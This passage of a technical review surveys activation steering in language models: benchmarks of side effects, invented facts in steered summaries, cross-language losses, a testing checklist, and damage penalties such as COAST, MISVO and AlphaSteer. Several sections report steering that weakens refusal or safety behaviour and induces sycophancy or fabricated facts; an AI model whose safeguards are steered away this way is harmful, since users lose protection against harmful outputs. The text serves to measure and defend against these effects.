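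One of their results shows that testing only the target behaviour and the behaviour closest to it can miss a large side effect. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a vector trained by gradient descent raised compliance with harmless requests from 84% to 88% and improved safety on harmful requests by 5 points, but it lowered MMLU accuracy from 62% to 33%. The other four methods lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3 points on the same model.

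Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks that Goyal and Daumé reviewed, eight included a check of general specificity, two included a check of control specificity, and none included a check of robust specificity. The lack of robust specificity checks matters because steering for benign purposes can weaken a model's safety behaviour even when results on ordinary tests look normal, as both they and *Steering Externalities* (2026) report.

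### Prompting as the baseline

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods under matched conditions using SteerScope, a suite of 15 metrics. One metric measures efficacy, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

The experiments used two sizes of Gemma-2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The targets were 500 concepts that the model had to work into its answers to everyday instructions. A second language model gave each answer separate scores from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The remaining side-effect metrics cover knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, formal instruction following, truthfulness, social bias, and the handling of harmful and harmless requests.

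Yang and colleagues ran most steering methods at 14 strengths, which gave a curve of side effects against efficacy for each. To get a single curve per method, they divided each of the eleven losses by its metric's range and averaged the results into a composite. A composite of 0.10 means that scores worsened by a tenth of their range on average.

Side effects generally rose with efficacy. A simple alternative to activation steering is to have a language model write a short instruction for each concept and place it before the user's request. No steering method, on either model, put more of the concept into the answers than this alternative while also having a lower composite side effect.

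The method that came closest was A-PSR, which learns a direction together with a gate that adjusts the steering strength at each token. On the 9B model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points with a composite of 0.12. On a subset of 50 text concepts, it raised the concept score more than the prompt did (1.41 points compared with 1.08), but it also reduced relevance more (0.20 points compared with 0.04).

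A prompt has one fixed strength, so a user who needs more of the concept than it delivers may have to use steering and accept the extra damage. But a prompt takes almost no effort to write, so a steering vector that delivers less of the concept and does more damage is hardly worth tuning.

This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, Yang and colleagues applied all single-layer methods at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the small model and 48% through the large one. A better choice of layer might improve some of the curves. Second, the targets are unusual. SteerScope takes its concepts and prompts from AxBench, an earlier benchmark in which the model should mention the concept even when it doesn't fit the question, so part of the lost relevance comes from the task itself. Goyal and Daumé object that this setup leaves specificity without a clear definition. Steering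 a trait like sycophancy might give different results.

Methods that train their intervention generally had better trade-offs than methods that compute it directly from activations, such as the difference of means. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because training provides feedback about the task, whereas a direction computed from activations does not directly constrain the model's behaviour. The training objective probably matters too. Linear probes learn to recognise a concept, not to produce it, and on the 50 text concepts they raised the small model's concept score by only 0.11 points, compared with 0.31 for the difference of means. This fits the earlier finding that an accurate probe can be useless for steering.

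Some weak interventions improved scores they were not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of α on the 2B model, gains on MMLU disappeared or turned into losses. If small disturbances were helpful in general, the sign would not matter, so the gains more likely came from an overlap between the concept and something useful for the test. A small gain on a protected benchmark therefore suggests entanglement, and a stronger intervention could still do harm.

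### What an average can hide

To test how much the prompting result depends on weighting the eleven metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions and checked how often another method beat the prompt on both efficacy and the reweighted composite.

| Weights | Prompt unbeaten, 2B model | Prompt unbeaten, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 100% | 100% |
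| Every combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Concentrated on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The result therefore holds up for users who care about a broad range of abilities. Someone who cares about only one or two has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a method that beats the prompt outright, and should look at the separate scores. The methods ranked differently on different metrics, particularly on the smaller model. Refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other metrics, so no other test can replace it.

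Averaging also dilutes a serious loss. If one metric falls by 22% of its range and ten stay the same, the composite is only 0.02. Gains cancel losses too, so a model that becomes 10 points better at mathematics and 10 points worse at following instructions gets a composite of zero.

*SteeringSafety* measures entanglement in a way that avoids the cancellation. For each dataset $d$ outside the target, it takes the change in the score $y_d$, squares it, averages over the $n$ datasets and takes the root:

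$$\text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}}-y_d\right)^2}$$

If one of eleven metrics falls by 22 points and the others don't change, the root mean square change is 6.6 points, while the mean fall is 2. The root mean square counts improvements as much as losses, so it suits an audit for unexpected changes better than a decision about whether the model got worse. Neither summary can replace a separate limit for each item that matters.

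The benchmark covers 18 datasets in nine areas of safety. Its creators tried to reduce refusal, hallucination or bias in three models using five steering methods, and measured the effects on the other areas. Social behaviour and normative judgment changed most, whatever the target. Social behaviour includes sycophancy, favouring particular brands and trying to prolong a conversation, while normative judgment covers everyday morality and political opinions. Changes in these two groups exceeded 10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and were about 5 points on the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points in every case.

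Researchers usually check a steered model on a few academic benchmarks, which can miss side effects because they cover the abilities that changed least. Part of this stability may come from a filter, however. By default, the procedure discards any combination of layer and coefficient that shifts the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, steering against refusal and hallucination became more effective, but entanglement often more than doubled.

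The filter takes little compute and is clearly useful, but it did not remove the large changes in social behaviour, possibly because it compares predictions only at the last token of the prompt, where the reply begins, and so cannot detect damage that builds up over a long answer. Another version of the procedure replaced the filter with a condition that added the vector only on prompts resembling the target cases. This usually gave a better trade-off, but it worked poorly for bias, where too many ordinary prompts met the condition.

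The side effects also depended on how the vector was made. On Llama-3.1-8B, two methods made the model's unsupported claims less frequent, but one also made it contradict the supplied text less often, while the other made it do so more often. A team that changes its method, model or target should therefore rerun all the tests.

### Side effects that nobody would list

The tests so far cover things a careful person might list in advance. Ong and colleagues tested more broadly, measuring how steering each of many behaviours affects the others. They defined 67 behaviours, from concision to empathy, and built a difference-of-means vector for each. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The team applied these to Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B at five strengths, and a judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly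 on a scale from 1 to 4. The slope of a score against the steering strength α measures how strongly steering one behaviour changes another. The experiment took about 128,000 answers per model.

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects for an average vector. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of α, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Ong and colleagues had chosen strengths that raised perplexity by at most 20%, so these changes appeared in text that still read normally, and a fluency test would have missed them.

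About 64% of the variation in the vectors' effects followed a single pattern, in which some vectors made answers more elaborate, with more examples, explanation and initiative, and others made them terser. Length alone explained at most 19% of the variation, so word counts capture only part of it.

Similarity between vectors predicts side effects poorly, though it is a common shortcut because measuring 67 behaviours takes a lot of work. Ong and colleagues found that it explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, even with the best of several similarity measures for each model. Finding that a steering vector was nearly at right angles to the refusal vector, for example, was no evidence that steering would leave refusal unchanged.

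Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show when steering towards A affects B differently from how steering towards B affects A. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

The size and direction of a side effect have different best predictors. Size depends more on the affected behaviour than on the steered one. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change easily whichever behaviour is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, for example, initiative and the use of examples were the affected behaviours in six of the nine strongest effects.

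To forecast the direction, Ong and colleagues used two linear models fitted to ordinary, unsteered text. A matrix $W$ predicts activations a few layers after the point of steering from the activations at that point. For each behaviour $j$, a probe $r_j$ predicts the judge's score from those later activations. The forecast effect of steering with vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ is then

$$r_j\cdot(Wv_i)$$

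$W$ comes from ridge regression. The penalty λ that gave the best forecasts was larger than the one that best reproduced the activations, so the right λ depended on what the result was for, as it does in steering.

Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecast effects, the forecast got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. On matched cases, the forecast and plain cosine similarity did not differ detectably in how often they got the sign right, but the forecast ranked side effects better, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 against 0.14 to 0.28. It also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector. Its correlations are still well below the roughly 0.8 to 0.9 that repeating the measurements would give, so a forecast can help a team decide what to test but cannot replace the tests.

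Ong and colleagues also ranked behaviours by how much they had moved on average under other steering vectors. This ranking identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. Of its top five behaviours, 42% to 54% were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. A team that steers the same model repeatedly would therefore benefit from keeping its old test results, because they show which behaviours are sensitive.

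### Text that reads well but is wrong

Benchmarks with short answers provide little evidence of how an intervention affects several sentences of free text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families while they summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The steering vectors, each a difference of means over 100 pairs, targeted topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They write λ for the steering coefficient, which this report calls α.

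Quality fell substantially once α went beyond 2 in either direction. The model first invented facts that suited the steering. For example, a summary steered toward positive sentiment might include a happy event that the article never mentioned. At still higher strengths, the text broke down into repetition of words linked to the target. The invented facts are more dangerous for users than the repetition because they can appear in fluent sentences, where only a comparison with the source will reveal them. Sentiment vectors caused more inventions than readability vectors, presumably because style can change without changing the content.

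Like Yang and colleagues, they compared steering with prompting. Prompting hardly affected summary quality. It gave weaker control than steering on small models but about equal control on larger ones. On Llama 1B, for example, a prompt for positive sentiment raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1, while steering raised it to 0.20 with α = 1 and 0.79 with α = 2.

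SteerScope doesn't test steering and prompting together, but Braun and colleagues found that the combination gave the best trade-off at moderate strengths. On Gemma 12B, an α of 0.5 with a matching prompt shifted sentiment about as far as an α of 1.5 without one. At a given α, adding the prompt also increased the damage, particularly above 1, so the benefit comes from using a smaller α. If a team's vector fails to beat a prompt, an obvious next step is to add the prompt and reduce α.

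Toxicity steering changed sentiment in Braun and colleagues' study, but the vectors generally did not change the other measured properties. Although Ong and colleagues found dozens of side effects per vector, they checked 67 properties rather than four, and initiative and empathy have less room to appear in a summary than in an open conversation. Finding no side effects on a short list of tests is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

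### Other languages and small training sets

A strength that is safe on English prompts may not be safe in other languages. Yang and colleagues chose each method's α on English instructions, then applied it to matched instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They always compared the steered model with the original model in the same language. The table lists the changes on Gemma-2-2B for the prompt and three steering methods, on the 0-to-2 scale. HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from a description of the target.

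| Method | Gain in concept: English → other | Loss of relevance: English → other | Loss of fluency: English → other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The intended effect carried over to the other languages almost unchanged, but the losses from HyperSteer and the difference of means more than doubled. Measuring only efficacy would have missed this. Of the 13 methods with a worthwhile effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and nine lost more fluency. The difference of means did better on the 9B model, where its fluency loss rose only from 0.14 to 0.20, but its relevance loss still rose from 0.38 to 0.67.

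Training data can also affect the trade-off. To measure sample efficiency, Yang and colleagues rebuilt each intervention from 6, 12, 36 or 72 labelled examples and calculated what share of the improvement from the full 144 it kept, using a single score that combined concept, relevance and fluency. HyperSteer and the difference of means kept a relatively large share with a few examples, while A-PSR and several other trained methods needed more. HyperSteer's result slightly overstates its sample efficiency, because its network had already been trained on other concepts.

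A method can keep a large share of its improvement with little data and still work poorly if that improvement was small. In a separate test with 24 examples on the 9B model, A-PSR improved the combined score by 0.91 points, while the difference of means improved it by 0.21. On the 2B model, the difference of means gained only 0.03, less than its typical variation between sets of 24 examples (0.04). A team with few examples should therefore build the vector from several subsets and check that the results agree.

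### A checklist

The tests below assume the team runs the original model, the steered or edited model, and a prompted model on the same questions with the same settings. Without the original model's results, the team can't tell a side effect from a weakness the model already had.

A test with few questions gives a noisy score. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 9 points with 20 questions and 1.3 points with 1,000. SteerScope has only 20 MMLU questions per concept, which is enough because it averages over 500 concepts. A team with a single vector can't average this way, so it needs hundreds of questions per test, plus a separate set reserved for final confirmation.

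Many of these tests use a language model as judge, and the judge needs checking too. The AxBench judge, which SteerScope also uses, had a correlation of 0.58 with human ratings, about the same as the 0.57 between human raters. That is good enough for averages over many answers but not for individual ones. In Ong and colleagues' study, agreement between the judge and one human rater met a preset threshold on only four of 15 behaviours. Reading a sample of answers for each behaviour is a sensible precaution.

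| What to protect | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions in general | KL divergence from the original model on ordinary prompts | Cheap enough to run at every strength, and rules out the most disruptive settings early. |
| Fluency | Judge's score and a count of repeated word pairs, on answers of realistic length | Strong steering leads to repetition, which short answers may not show. |
| Faithfulness | Comparison of summaries or answers with their source text | Invented facts appear before the text breaks down. |
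| Knowledge | MMLU or a similar test in the model's field of use | A vector can leave related behaviour intact and still halve this score. |
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems with written solutions | Errors can build up over a long solution, and multiple-choice questions would miss them. |
| Instruction following | Relevance score, plus instructions that a program can check | Steered answers can drift off the question while remaining fluent. |
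| Safety behaviour | Share of harmful requests declined and of harmless requests answered, on ordinary and unfamiliar inputs | Refusal of harmless requests does not track other scores, and steering for benign purposes can weaken safety. |
| Behaviours close to the target | Cases in which the old behaviour was right, such as agreeing with a correct student | General benchmarks do not contain these cases. |
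| Social behaviour and style | Judge's scores for sycophancy, initiative, use of examples and level of detail | These move easily under many different vectors. |
| Other languages | The fluency, relevance and safety tests in each language that users write in | Efficacy can carry over unchanged while side effects double. |
| Neighbouring facts, after a weight edit | Questions about subjects similar to the edited one | Similar subjects have similar keys, so an edit changes their values most. |

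## Choosing what the penalty counts as damage

A setting such as λ = 10 has no meaning until a measure of damage is chosen, because λ multiplies that measure. In the general penalised problem, damage is $\tfrac12u^\top Au$, where $u$ is the vector added to the activations and $A$ is the damage matrix. Multiplying $A$ by 100 and dividing λ by 100 gives the same intervention, so the overall scale of $A$ is only a matter of units. The relative penalties on different directions matter much more, because they determine the direction of the best intervention, and adjusting λ cannot correct them if they are badly chosen.

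Most steering methods use one of four measures, whether or not they state it:

| Measure of damage | What counts as costly | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | Movement in any direction, equally | Nothing |
| Second moment of activations | Movement in directions where activations are usually large | Activations on ordinary text |
| Fisher information of the output | Movement that changes next-token probabilities | The model's probabilities on ordinary text |
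| Protected subspace | Any movement within the subspace, at an effectively infinite price | Examples of what must not change |

### A worked example in two directions

Suppose activations have only two dimensions. The target behaviour responds equally to both, so its gradient is $g=(1,1)$, but movement along the first does ten times as much damage:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Penalising Euclidean length gives a vector along $g$. If the user knows $A$ and uses it in the penalty, the vector instead lies along $A^{-1}g=(0.1,\,1)$, mostly in the direction that causes less damage. The table compares these and two other vectors, each scaled to produce a gain of 1.

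| Costs assumed by the user | Vector | True damage |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.375 |
| Correct: 10 and 1 | (0.09, 0.91) | 0.455 |
| Infinite for the first direction | (0, 1) | 0.500 |
| Reversed: 1 and 10 | (0.91, 0.09) | 4.136 |

Damage grows with the square of the gain, so the ratios are the same at every strength. The correct matrix reduces damage by a factor of three at equal efficacy.

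Rough knowledge of which directions are fragile is nearly as good as exact knowledge here, since banning the first direction causes only 10% more damage than the optimum. But reversing the penalty weights causes three times as much damage as the plain vector, so a bad matrix can add as much damage as a good one prevents. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for a user who has no evidence about which directions are fragile.

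### Activations as a guide to damage

One source of evidence is how the model normally uses its activation space. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the hypothesis that models represent features as directions. If $f$ is the direction of some feature other than the target, changing an activation from $h$ to $x$ changes the reading of that feature by $f\cdot(x-h)$. Squaring this and averaging over features gives their measure of damage:

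$$\mathbb E\big[(f\cdot(x-h))^2\big]=(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $ff^\top$. Nobody can list all the features of a model, so the paper substitutes the second moment of the activations, which is the average of $hh^\top$ over 100,000 tokens of web text. The penalty is then heavier for changes in directions where ordinary activations are large.

The text used to collect activations determines what the penalty protects, so a team with a tutoring model could use mathematics lessons. The team could also build $\Sigma$ from a learned dictionary of features, with a separate weight for each. Users could then protect named features, but this method requires training another network for every layer and ignores the fact that some features tend to occur together.

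Their method, COAST, has no λ. It fixes the size of the intended change and looks for the least damaging way to make it:

$$\min_x\;(x-h)^\top\Sigma\,(x-h)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|x\|=1,\quad d\cdot x=c$$

All vectors have length one during the calculation, and the method restores the activation's original length at the end. The vector $d$ is the steering direction, and $c$ is the cosine that the new activation must have with it. (The paper writes α for this cosine.)

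If all directions are penalized equally, the solution is to rotate $h$ straight towards $d$ until the cosine reaches $c$. This is spherical linear interpolation, or Slerp, a standard way of moving between two points on a sphere. If the penalties differ, COAST starts from the Slerp solution and uses gradient descent to move away from heavily penalized directions, satisfying both constraints at every step.

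To check the measure of damage, Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-14B at many strengths and compared average damage with accuracy on six benchmarks. The correlation was below −0.9 on each. This is weaker support for $\Sigma$ than it seems, because both quantities change as the intervention gets stronger, so plain Euclidean length would probably correlate with accuracy too. The advantage of $\Sigma$ should show when two interventions have the same length but point in different directions.

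They then steered four models to change their refusal behaviour. At equal success rates, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than vector addition. Its success rates were also up to 30% higher than those of Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, vector addition reached a success rate of 30–40% but reduced benchmark performance by 10–20%, while Angular Steering preserved benchmark performance but had a success rate below 10%.

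The comparison with Slerp shows how much of this comes from the damage matrix, since the two methods differ in nothing else. These are averages over all strengths, in percent:

| Model | Success: Slerp → COAST | Accuracy: Slerp → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 → 54.8 | 60.1 → 60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 → 52.1 | 66.0 → 65.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 → 19.5 | 71.9 → 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 → 6.9 | 71.4 → 71.4 |

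Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so most of these differences are too small to interpret. Nearly all of COAST's advantage over vector addition must come from what it shares with Slerp.

The settings may explain why the matrix made so little difference. Nguyen and colleagues scale $\Sigma$ so that its largest eigenvalue is 1, then take a single gradient step of size 0.3. This step undoes about 60% of the movement along the strongest direction, but only 0.6% along a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.01. Because $\Sigma$ is not centred, its strongest direction is probably close to the average activation. If that direction accounted for a fifth of the sum of the eigenvalues in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the other eigenvalues would average about 0.001, and the step would leave movement in those directions almost unchanged. More steps would give the matrix more influence, so the number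 of steps is also a regularization setting. With one step, COAST generated text 1–4% more slowly than the unsteered model.

### Should the activation keep its length?

Slerp and COAST both preserve the activation's length, while vector addition usually changes it. A small push $u$ keeps the length of an activation $h$ the same only if $h\cdot u=0$, so neither method can move the activation along $h$. This amounts to a damage matrix with an infinite penalty on the direction of $h$.

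The argument for this constraint is that later parts of the network were trained on activations of typical size. The constraint also makes a strength setting mean the same thing for long and short activations. But if a vector of fixed length must have cosine $c$ with $d$, its component orthogonal to $d$ can only be $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ times the total length.

| Cosine with the steering direction | Length left for everything else |
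|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

At strong settings, a rotation erases most of what the activation contained, including information about the text, while vector addition keeps that content and increases the activation's norm.

The difference between adding and rotating matters less than it seems when the vector goes into the residual stream, because most transformers rescale the input of each attention and MLP block to a standard size. If both methods produce the same direction, the next block receives the same input. But adding makes the vector in the residual stream itself longer, so later updates change its direction less, while rotating makes the original content smaller relative to those updates.

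Nguyen and colleagues instead steered just after the rescaling, where the blocks receive the vector at its full length. Vector addition can do extra damage there, so their results may overstate how much preserving length helps with ordinary steering vectors.

Their experiments also provide little evidence about strong settings. For each token, they multiplied the target cosine by the absolute value of the activation's existing cosine with $d$. An activation with a cosine of 0.1 could therefore only end up between −0.1 and 0.1. This rule lets the method shrink, remove or reverse the component along $d$ but never enlarge it, so the rest of the activation never has to shrink. Vector addition had no such limit, which is another reason it did more damage.

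For gentle steering, preserving the activation's length hardly matters, because adding a vector one tenth as long as the activation, at right angles to it, lengthens the activation by only 0.5%. For strong steering, testing with and without length preservation at the same angle is better than assuming that preserving length is safer.

### The output as a guide to damage

The size of a direction's activations can be a poor guide to how much the direction affects what the model writes. An alternative is to measure damage at the output, by KL divergence from the original model. As argued earlier, this divergence must be quadratic for small pushes. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the matrix in that quadratic form as its penalty.

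They add the steering vector $u$ to the last activation, just before the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ converts it into token scores. The score of token $i$ then changes by $\delta_i$, the $i$-th entry of $W_{\text{out}}u$. If $p_i$ is the token's original probability, its new probability is

$$q_i=\frac{p_i\,e^{\delta_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_j}}$$

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence, with the changed model first, gives

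$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_i q_i\delta_i-\log\sum_j p_j e^{\delta_j}$$

For small changes, the first term is approximately the mean of the $\delta_i$ plus their variance, where both use the original probabilities as weights. The second term is approximately the mean plus half the variance. The means cancel, and half the variance remains:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p(\delta)=\tfrac12\,u^\top F u,\qquad F=W_{\text{out}}^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W_{\text{out}}$$

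$F$ is the *Fisher information* matrix, which measures how sensitive a probability distribution is to changes in its parameters. A push that raises every token's score by the same amount has zero variance, so the penalty is zero, as it should be, because the probabilities don't change. Changing the scores of tokens that the model would almost never choose adds very little to the penalty. The penalty also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose a push raises one of two possible tokens by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. The penalty is 0.005 if each token had a probability of 0.5, but only 0.0002 if the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01.

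The approximation is only reliable for small pushes. In the earlier example, an intervention changed the probabilities of two equally likely tokens to 0.9 and 0.1. The formula gives 0.60, but the true divergence in this order is 0.37. The formula can also underestimate the divergence. Entesari and colleagues prove that neither the formula's value nor the true divergence can exceed $\tfrac12\|W_{\text{out}}u\|^2$, which is useful when a guarantee matters more than a close estimate.

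Their method, MISVO, searches for new steering vectors for each prompt, with a separate vector $u_t$ for every token position $t$ in the answer. It maximises

$$\mathbb E[\text{reward}]-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_t u_t^\top F_t u_t$$

where the reward is a score that another program gives to the finished answer. In each round, the method samples a batch of answers, scores them and adjusts the vectors. The first batch is unsteered, so it also supplies the probabilities for estimating $F_t$ at no extra sampling cost. MISVO then keeps these matrices fixed. This ignores the fact that steering one token changes the text that follows, but Entesari and colleagues prove that the error in the penalty's gradient is negligible when the vectors are small.

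They tested MISVO on seven combinations of model and task, four with open-ended questions and three with programming problems. It had the highest average reward in six, one of them a tie with the best of an equal number of unsteered answers. A separate test with 100 prompts on LFM2.5-1.2B, a small model, compared penalties:

| Method | Reward | Length of all vectors together | KL divergence per answer |
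|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty (MISVO) | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| KL divergence itself as the penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best of 256 unsteered answers | 8.89 | – | – |

The Fisher penalty reduced divergence by 71% compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. Shorter vectors explain only part of this. If divergence grew with the square of length, shortening the vectors from 475 to 340 would have reduced it from 162 to about 83. The further drop to 47.5 suggests that the penalty also moved the vectors into less damaging directions. The differences in reward are less certain, because rewards had a standard deviation of about 3 across prompts.

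Surprisingly, penalising KL divergence directly worked worse than penalising an approximation of it. A plausible reason is that the exact gradient includes each token's effect on all later text, which has to be estimated from a few noisy samples. The experiment did not test this explanation.

The Euclidean penalty produced vectors a seventh as long as MISVO's that barely changed the model, so it was much stronger in practice. This result therefore does not show that the Euclidean penalty is bad. Entesari and colleagues used λ = 1 for MISVO throughout and did not sweep it. The same λ can penalize much more strongly with one matrix than with another, so a fair comparison would sweep λ separately for each penalty and compare rewards at equal divergence.

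A divergence of 47.5 is also not small. Answers had at most 512 tokens, so it averages at least 0.09 per token, close to the limit of 0.1 that SteeringSafety's filter sets at the single position it checks. On open-ended questions, the same reward model was used to guide the search and score the results, so the gains may partly reflect that model's quirks.

The Fisher matrix is harder to use for an ordinary steering vector, which is added at a middle layer. The derivation still holds, but the matrix becomes $J^\top FJ$, where $J$ describes how the last activation responds to small changes at the steered layer. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt and takes much more computation. A team with only a few candidate vectors doesn't need the whole matrix. It can add each vector with a small $\alpha$ on unrelated prompts, measure the KL divergence and divide by $\alpha^2$ to get a single number for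 the damage in that direction.

MISVO instead measures divergence on the same prompt it is meant to improve. Its penalty therefore limits change in general, including the intended change, and does not separate side effects from efficacy.

### Closing off a subspace

Sometimes a user can say exactly where the intervention should do nothing. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, wanted models to refuse more jailbreak attacks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) without refusing ordinary requests. They replace the fixed steering vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a vector from the current activation:

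$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\Delta h$$

The aim is for $\Delta h$ to be zero on ordinary prompts and to equal a fixed refusal vector $r$ on attacks. (The paper's symbols are the reverse of those used here: its λ is the steering coefficient and its α the penalty.)

Sheng and colleagues first protect against side effects. They put the activations from about 14,000 ordinary prompts into the columns of a matrix $H_0$ and compute the eigenvectors of $H_0H_0^\top$. The eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero are directions in which none of these activations has a component. If $U$ is the matrix with these eigenvectors as its columns, then $P=UU^\top$ keeps the part of an activation that lies in those directions and removes the rest. Setting $\Delta=MP$ therefore gives $\Delta H_0=MPH_0=0$ for any matrix $M$.

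Ridge regression then determines $M$. With attack activations in the columns of $H_1$, and a copy of $r$ for each of them in $R$, the problem is

$$\min_M\;\|MPH_1-R\|^2+\lambda\|MP\|^2$$

The projection leaves only the directions in which ordinary activations are smallest, and attack activations are probably small there too. Producing a full-length refusal vector from such small inputs requires large weights, which would also amplify noise, so the ridge term is important. Sheng and colleagues generally set λ to 10.

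In practice, no direction is completely unused, because these models have only a few thousand dimensions and 14,000 varied prompts will put at least a little activation into all of them. No eigenvalue is exactly zero, so a strict version of the method could not steer at all. AlphaSteer therefore treats the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, this protects about 1,600 of the 4,096 directions and leaves about 2,500 free for steering.

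This cutoff is itself a regularization choice, and probably a more consequential one than λ. Treating more eigenvalues as zero gives the regression more directions to work with, but allows more steering on ordinary prompts. Treating fewer as zero protects ordinary prompts better, but leaves less to distinguish attacks by. It is a hard cutoff of the kind discussed earlier. A soft version would replace the projection with a second penalty, $\mu\|\Delta H_0\|^2$, which gives

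$$\Delta=RH_1^\top\left(H_1H_1^\top+\mu H_0H_0^\top+\lambda I\right)^{-1}$$

As μ grows, steering on ordinary prompts shrinks towards zero, and the strict projection is the limit as μ goes to infinity. AlphaEdit, a weight-editing method covered in a later section, uses the same kind of projection.

The results were strong. The utility score averages four tests: answering harmless questions that sound dangerous, following instructions, and two sets of mathematics problems.

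| Model | Attacks refused (%): unsteered / plain vector / AlphaSteer | Utility: unsteered / plain vector / AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48 / 100 / 92 | 67 / 29 / 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21 / 100 / 97 | 78 / 20 / 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25 / 99 / 98 | 64 / 2 / 62 |

The comparison with the plain vector favours AlphaSteer, because a smaller α would have reduced utility less. But models with AlphaSteer also refused more attacks on average, and lost less utility, than models with any of four other published defences. The training data contained none of the attack types used in the test.

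Ordinary prompts are protected only to the extent that $H_0$ represents them. Sheng and colleagues included general instructions and mathematics problems similar to those in the utility tests, but made sure that none were test questions. A team whose users write in other languages or send long documents should add such prompts to $H_0$ and test them separately.

AlphaSteer limits which inputs the model is steered on, whereas COAST and MISVO limit the direction of the push. When AlphaSteer does act, it pushes along roughly the original refusal vector, with all of that vector's side effects. This suits a behaviour like refusal, which should change only on some prompts, but it would help less with a trait like concision, which should change on all of them.

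### Estimating the matrix before inverting it

The best vector, $A^{-1}g$, divides by the penalty on each direction, so errors in the smallest penalties have the largest effect. If sampling noise makes the estimated penalty on a direction ten times too small, the vector's component along that direction will be ten times too large.

Such errors are systematic. Suppose the true matrix has an eigenvalue of 1 in each of 4,096 directions, and a user estimates it from independent, normally distributed samples. The sample will understate the variance in some directions and overstate it in others, so the estimated eigenvalues spread out on both sides of 1. Standard results for large random matrices show that using the inverse of an estimate from $n$ samples in $p$ dimensions, instead of the true inverse, multiplies damage by about $n/(n-p)$ at equal gain, whatever the true matrix is.

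| Samples | Estimated eigenvalues (true value 1) | Damage relative to the best vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 0.002 to 3.8 | 11 |
| 8,192 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.64 to 1.4 | 1.04 |

With 6,144 samples, the factor is 3, which would cancel a threefold reduction like the one in the two-direction example. With fewer samples than dimensions, the matrix has no inverse. Tokens from the same document resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens carry less information than 100,000 independent samples.

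The remedy is to shrink the matrix before inverting it. The simplest way is to add a constant κ to every eigenvalue:

$$u\propto(A+\kappa I)^{-1}g$$

At κ = 0 this is the full correction, and as κ grows the vector turns back towards the plain direction $g$. Unlike λ in the linear-gain model, κ changes the vector's direction. A small κ adds very little damage even when the matrix is exact. In the two-direction example, κ = 1 raises damage from 0.455 to 0.476, and κ = 10 raises it to 0.84, still well below the plain vector's 1.375.

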